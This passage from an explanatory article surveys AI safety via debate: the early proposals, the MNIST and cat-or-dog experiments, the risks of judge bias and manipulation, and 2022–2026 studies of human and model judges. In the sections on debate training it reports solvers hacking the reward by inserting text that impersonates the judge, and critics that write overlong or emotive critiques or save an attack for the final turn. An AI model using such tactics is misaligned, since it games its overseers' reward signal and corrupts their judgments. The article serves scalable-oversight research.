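But he added that this way of splitting the task is dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because it rewards whatever scores well. He wanted a safer way to split it, and again saw no reason why finding one would take an expert. He didn't say what a safer split would look like for code-breaking, so he answered the objection about ability better than the one about safety. He also granted that for some problems, trial and error may be the only option.

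Christiano said that his main argument for debate in 2015 was that the debaters choose which subquestions to train on. An error deep in an amplification tree may never come up in training, but a debater who knows where it is can steer straight to it. In a tree with ten two-way splits and one false answer at the bottom, a random path has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the error. Choosing the subquestions doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, where neither debater knows where the error is.

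Christiano's early blog post *Adversarial collaboration*, on Arbital, contains much of the idea behind debate. In its scenario, an employer hires people much smarter than themselves to design an AI. Team A proposes a design and team B tries to convince the employer that it is bad, with several rounds of rebuttal. Ideally, team B knows everything team A knows and can listen in on team A's thinking. Christiano wanted a new team A for each round, so that nobody could gain from having their first plan rejected.

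### Combining the two

In 2018 Christiano suggested combining the methods by training models to predict how a debate on each subquestion would turn out. OpenAI's next experiments made splitting questions into subquestions part of the debates themselves. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that they ran in the second half of 2019. They began with free-form debates, but dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points.

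The team therefore had each debater support their position with two to four claims and object to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate. Amplification also splits a problem into smaller parts, but here the debaters do the splitting.

They also let a debater question copies of the opponent taken from earlier in the debate. Much like the independent copies in amplification, each copy has no access to what has happened since, so it can't adapt its answer to fit later arguments. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time.

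In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that debate might not need factored cognition, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into manageable pieces. Demski assumed instead that the flaw in any bad argument can be explained in a way a person would accept, and that if the explanation is itself bad, its flaw can be explained too.

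In his version of the game, a debater earns one point for a convincing refutation, loses two when refuted, and can concede at any time. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each statement, and the opponent refutes every lie if it continues. If the penalty were one point, a lie would earn 0.1 points on average (1 − 0.9), so a debater would benefit from lying. The two-point penalty turns that into an average loss of 0.8 points (1 − 1.8).

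This game isn't zero-sum, and Demski later conceded that he had no good argument for preferring it. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. His argument also supports a weaker form of debate, which can solve roughly the problems in NP. He suggested that a judge who needed more could start further debates on individual points, which would reintroduce amplification.

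Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that amplification needs people who can find a good way to split a question, while debate only needs such a split to exist, with each step simple enough for a person to check. The debaters, however, have to be strong enough to find it.

Recent protocols, including prover-estimator debate, also leave the splitting to the AI. In the basic form, one debater splits a claim into parts and the other picks the part to test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large change to a program. One debater writes the code, and the other says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version behaves differently. The judge only has to check which version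 is installed.

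## Does the honest side win in practice?

In 2018, language models couldn't yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge saw only a few points of it. This gap represented debaters understanding more than the judge. One debater had to be honest and the other had to lie. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to win should learn it.

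### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits drawn in white on black. One judge, a small neural network trained to name a digit from six non-black pixels chosen at random, was right 59.4% of the time. Another, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. Neither judge learned during the debates, because training them on the right answers would have assumed knowledge that debate is meant to do without.

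Each player names a digit, and the two take turns revealing one non-black pixel until the judge has seen six pixels (or four). The judge scores both digits, and the player whose digit scores higher wins. In one game, the picture shows a 5 and the liar says 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom to suggest the loop of a 6. The honest player answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

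The debaters were untrained, and a search program chose each of their moves by exploring 10,000 possible continuations and using the judge to determine who would win. So the experiment shows what happens when both sides play very well, but not whether training would produce such players.

Irving and colleagues ran the game in two versions. With precommitment, the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. The program tried all nine wrong digits for each picture, and the liar won if any of them fooled the judge. Without precommitment, the liar didn't name a digit, and won if the judge chose any wrong digit from the ten.

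| Pixels | Judge on random pixels | Who moves first | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Precommitment helps the honest player because the liar can't wait to see which pixels are revealed and then choose a lie that fits them. Moving second helps either player. The second player can use any strategy that would win for the first player by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel, and also chooses the last pixel. With four pixels and no precommitment, an honest player who moves first does hardly better than randomly chosen pixels.

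Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because players could only reveal pixels that weren't black, so an honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would be white.

### What the win rates leave out

The best-known result, the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, compares two different tasks. With random pixels, the judge picks one digit out of ten, while with precommitment it only compares two. The liar's nine attempts partly offset this easier choice, but the honest player can choose different pixels against each lie. The version without precommitment keeps all ten digits as options, so the rise from 59.4% to 74.4% is a fairer measure of what an honest debater adds.

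A player also can't invent pixels, though it can choose misleading ones. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs some evidence of this kind, because two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. But in a debate in words, most statements are claims that the judge has to decide whether to believe.

The paper doesn't report how the judge would do under consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later version of the experiment, adds this comparison. The agent isn't assigned to be honest or to lie. It chooses four of a picture's 36 squares to show the judge and names whichever answer the judge will score highest.

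With a fixed judge, a consultant's accuracy fell by 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of images when it searched harder for persuasive squares, while accuracy under debate stayed about level. However, debate never did more than 2.9% better than a consultant with no skill at choosing squares. Such a consultant in effect averages the judge's opinion over many random samples.

The researchers then trained judges on the debates, so that they learned to account for selective evidence. On MNIST, a judge that saw only the squares was right 95.8% of the time with a consultant and at most 92.3% with two debaters. An opponent made little difference to judges that allowed for selective evidence, though it had helped those that didn't.

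### Cat or dog

The other game in the 2018 paper is played by people. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One debater, chosen at random, has to lie. The debaters can say anything they like and draw rectangles to show which part of the picture they mean. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge.

Suppose Alice honestly says that the picture shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob says it is a dog playing in grass, and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to lie again, and eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice reveals. One pixel each is enough, because a debater can use it to disprove a false claim about a colour, and a debater who doesn't is accepting the claim.

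Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they played only informally and published no win rates. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to construct a detailed lie, though AI systems may find it easier.

Vaniver, a LessWrong user who played several times, came away more optimistic about debate but doubted that the game would extend to harder questions. Eyes work well as evidence because a cat's pupil can be a tall slit while a dog's is round, so the debaters have to disagree about some pixel near its edge. Whiskers are also good evidence of a cat, but nobody can prove a whisker with one pixel, because a single pale dot could just as well be light reflecting off fur.

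Debaters can also disagree about what an image shows even when they agree about every pixel. Vaniver noted that in one picture of a cat, a liar could say a dark patch on the chest was a chocolate Labrador's nose. Revealing a pixel wouldn't help, since both sides accept that the patch is dark, so the judge would have to know something about animals. In another game, Vaniver argued honestly that the colouring was tortoiseshell, which dogs can't have. A judge who didn't know this might have believed an invented fact just as readily.

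Another reader suggested that debaters could quote exact colour values for many pixels, and that an honest debater could sometimes educate the judge, for example by pointing to a textbook. That reader had no solution for cases where this fails, which Vaniver expected to be common in the questions that matter. Two debaters arguing over whether a new drug is good for people may accept the same measurements and still dispute what follows from them.

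### Biased judges and unstable training

The 2018 paper discusses several ways human judges could fail. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may never change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues took their complexity argument to mean that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate in practice. They didn't know whether people are above that threshold. In case people aren't, they suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or teaching people to judge.

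Judges may also have to rule on things they don't understand. In one example, the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. They narrow the dispute to a single step. Both accept that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could include a step that only looked logical.

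A strong enough system might also talk the judge into doing something dangerous. The paper offers two defences: statements are short, and the opponent can win by pointing out any attempt at manipulation. Wei Dai doubted that the opponent could do this in time, because it would have to know of the same weakness in the judge, notice that the other debater was exploiting it, and convince the judge before the manipulation took effect. Christiano replied that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack." He thought short statements would help but not solve the problem.

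Irving, Christiano and Amodei also hoped that the first successful manipulations would be easy to spot, for instance because one side suddenly won whenever it moved first. But as Wei Dai pointed out, some weaknesses matter only for some questions. A judge prone to conspiracy theories, for example, might be easy to exploit only on history or current events.

Even with a good judge, training might not settle on honest play. It could cycle between honesty and lying. A debater who is losing also has a reason to gamble, just as a Go player who is behind will start a big fight, and a misleading statement may be the best gamble available.

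### Can a debate change people's minds?

Studies from 2022 to 2024 gave mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer reading-comprehension questions. Longer debates helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but without such hidden information, judges were not reliably more accurate with debate than when answering alone. A 2023 attempt to train models as debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported a significant gain.

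*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether debate can overcome people's existing beliefs. Its 507 human judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a statement about 1970s policy on them. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

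Among judges who read a debate and then answered alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who talked to a consultant, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so the final scores are closer together than the gains suggest. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is also a weak guide for training. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, which supports the 2018 suggestion of using several judges. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

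Unlike in the 2018 game, the experimenters assigned the sides and nobody trained the debaters. The experiment therefore tests whether people can recognise the honest side, but not whether training a system to win debates would make it honest.

### Weaker models as judges

The 2018 proposal leaves most of the judging to a model trained to predict human verdicts. Carro and colleagues tested ordinary models as judges and found the weaker ones unreliable. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate seems to have strengthened Claude Sonnet 4's existing beliefs. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had instructions to hold a false belief about the topic, and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true.

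Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weak judge. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

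*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 rewrite by the same researchers, says that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help. Irving and colleagues had predicted a similar threshold, though five pairings are too few to show where it lies. The game also wasn't zero-sum, since the critic could agree with the answer and both players could win.

A different format may suit the weakest judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. A weaker model then judged, and was right 62.1% of the time after collaboration,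 49.2% after debate (about chance), and 57.0% after seeing two separate arguments with no exchange between the models.

However, the collaborating models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer, so it was hardly supervising them. Always siding with the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly trying to be right, an assumption the 2018 paper avoided by making the debaters opponents. The debates also lacked the training that teaches models to start with better answers in the 2018 proposal. With stronger judges, collaboration lost its advantage and debate did about three points better.

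### Training the debaters

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to the original proposal by training the debaters. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same network plays both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25.

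A comparison solver trained without a critic became more accurate at first and then less accurate, while its rewards kept rising. It had learned judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. For example, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy.

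At its best, the solver trained by debate got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% for the one without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the other two, which was only 4.7 percentage points. Keeping that accuracy as training continues matters more than the two-point gain, because nobody can tell when to stop training without knowing the true answers.

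Bob, the critic, also hacked the judge. In early runs his critiques grew longer and longer, which the judge favored, and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think training with debate probably leads to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. The limit also leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

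Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had less success in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, as the judge. The solver became more accurate and outperformed one trained without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the game, the critic would first call a solution correct, then attack it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge also came to reject correct solutions, but more slowly. The published training curves come from a single random seed, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

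Having the last word had already been an advantage in the MNIST game. The 2018 paper suggested letting the debaters speak simultaneously, playing each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go. Wells and colleagues mention simultaneous final statements and a penalty for critiques that the solver can show to be spurious as possible fixes.

Both training experiments also drop the 2018 rule that lets the debaters give the same answer. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, so if the solution is right, the critic can gain only by misleading the judge. In most of their runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did. Some of the judge hacking may therefore come from dropping the 2018 rule and not from debate as first proposed.

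The cycles that Irving and colleagues feared didn't clearly appear. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and found that both improved early in training and then levelled off. It is less clear how much self-play contributes. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, using a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than using none. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* that improving both sides gave about the same result as improving the solver against a fixed critic. They made these improvements by generating many attempts and selecting those that scored well, rather than by training the models.

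Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately, using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for that, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. This is a problem for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a debater who has spotted a lie still has to convince the judge.
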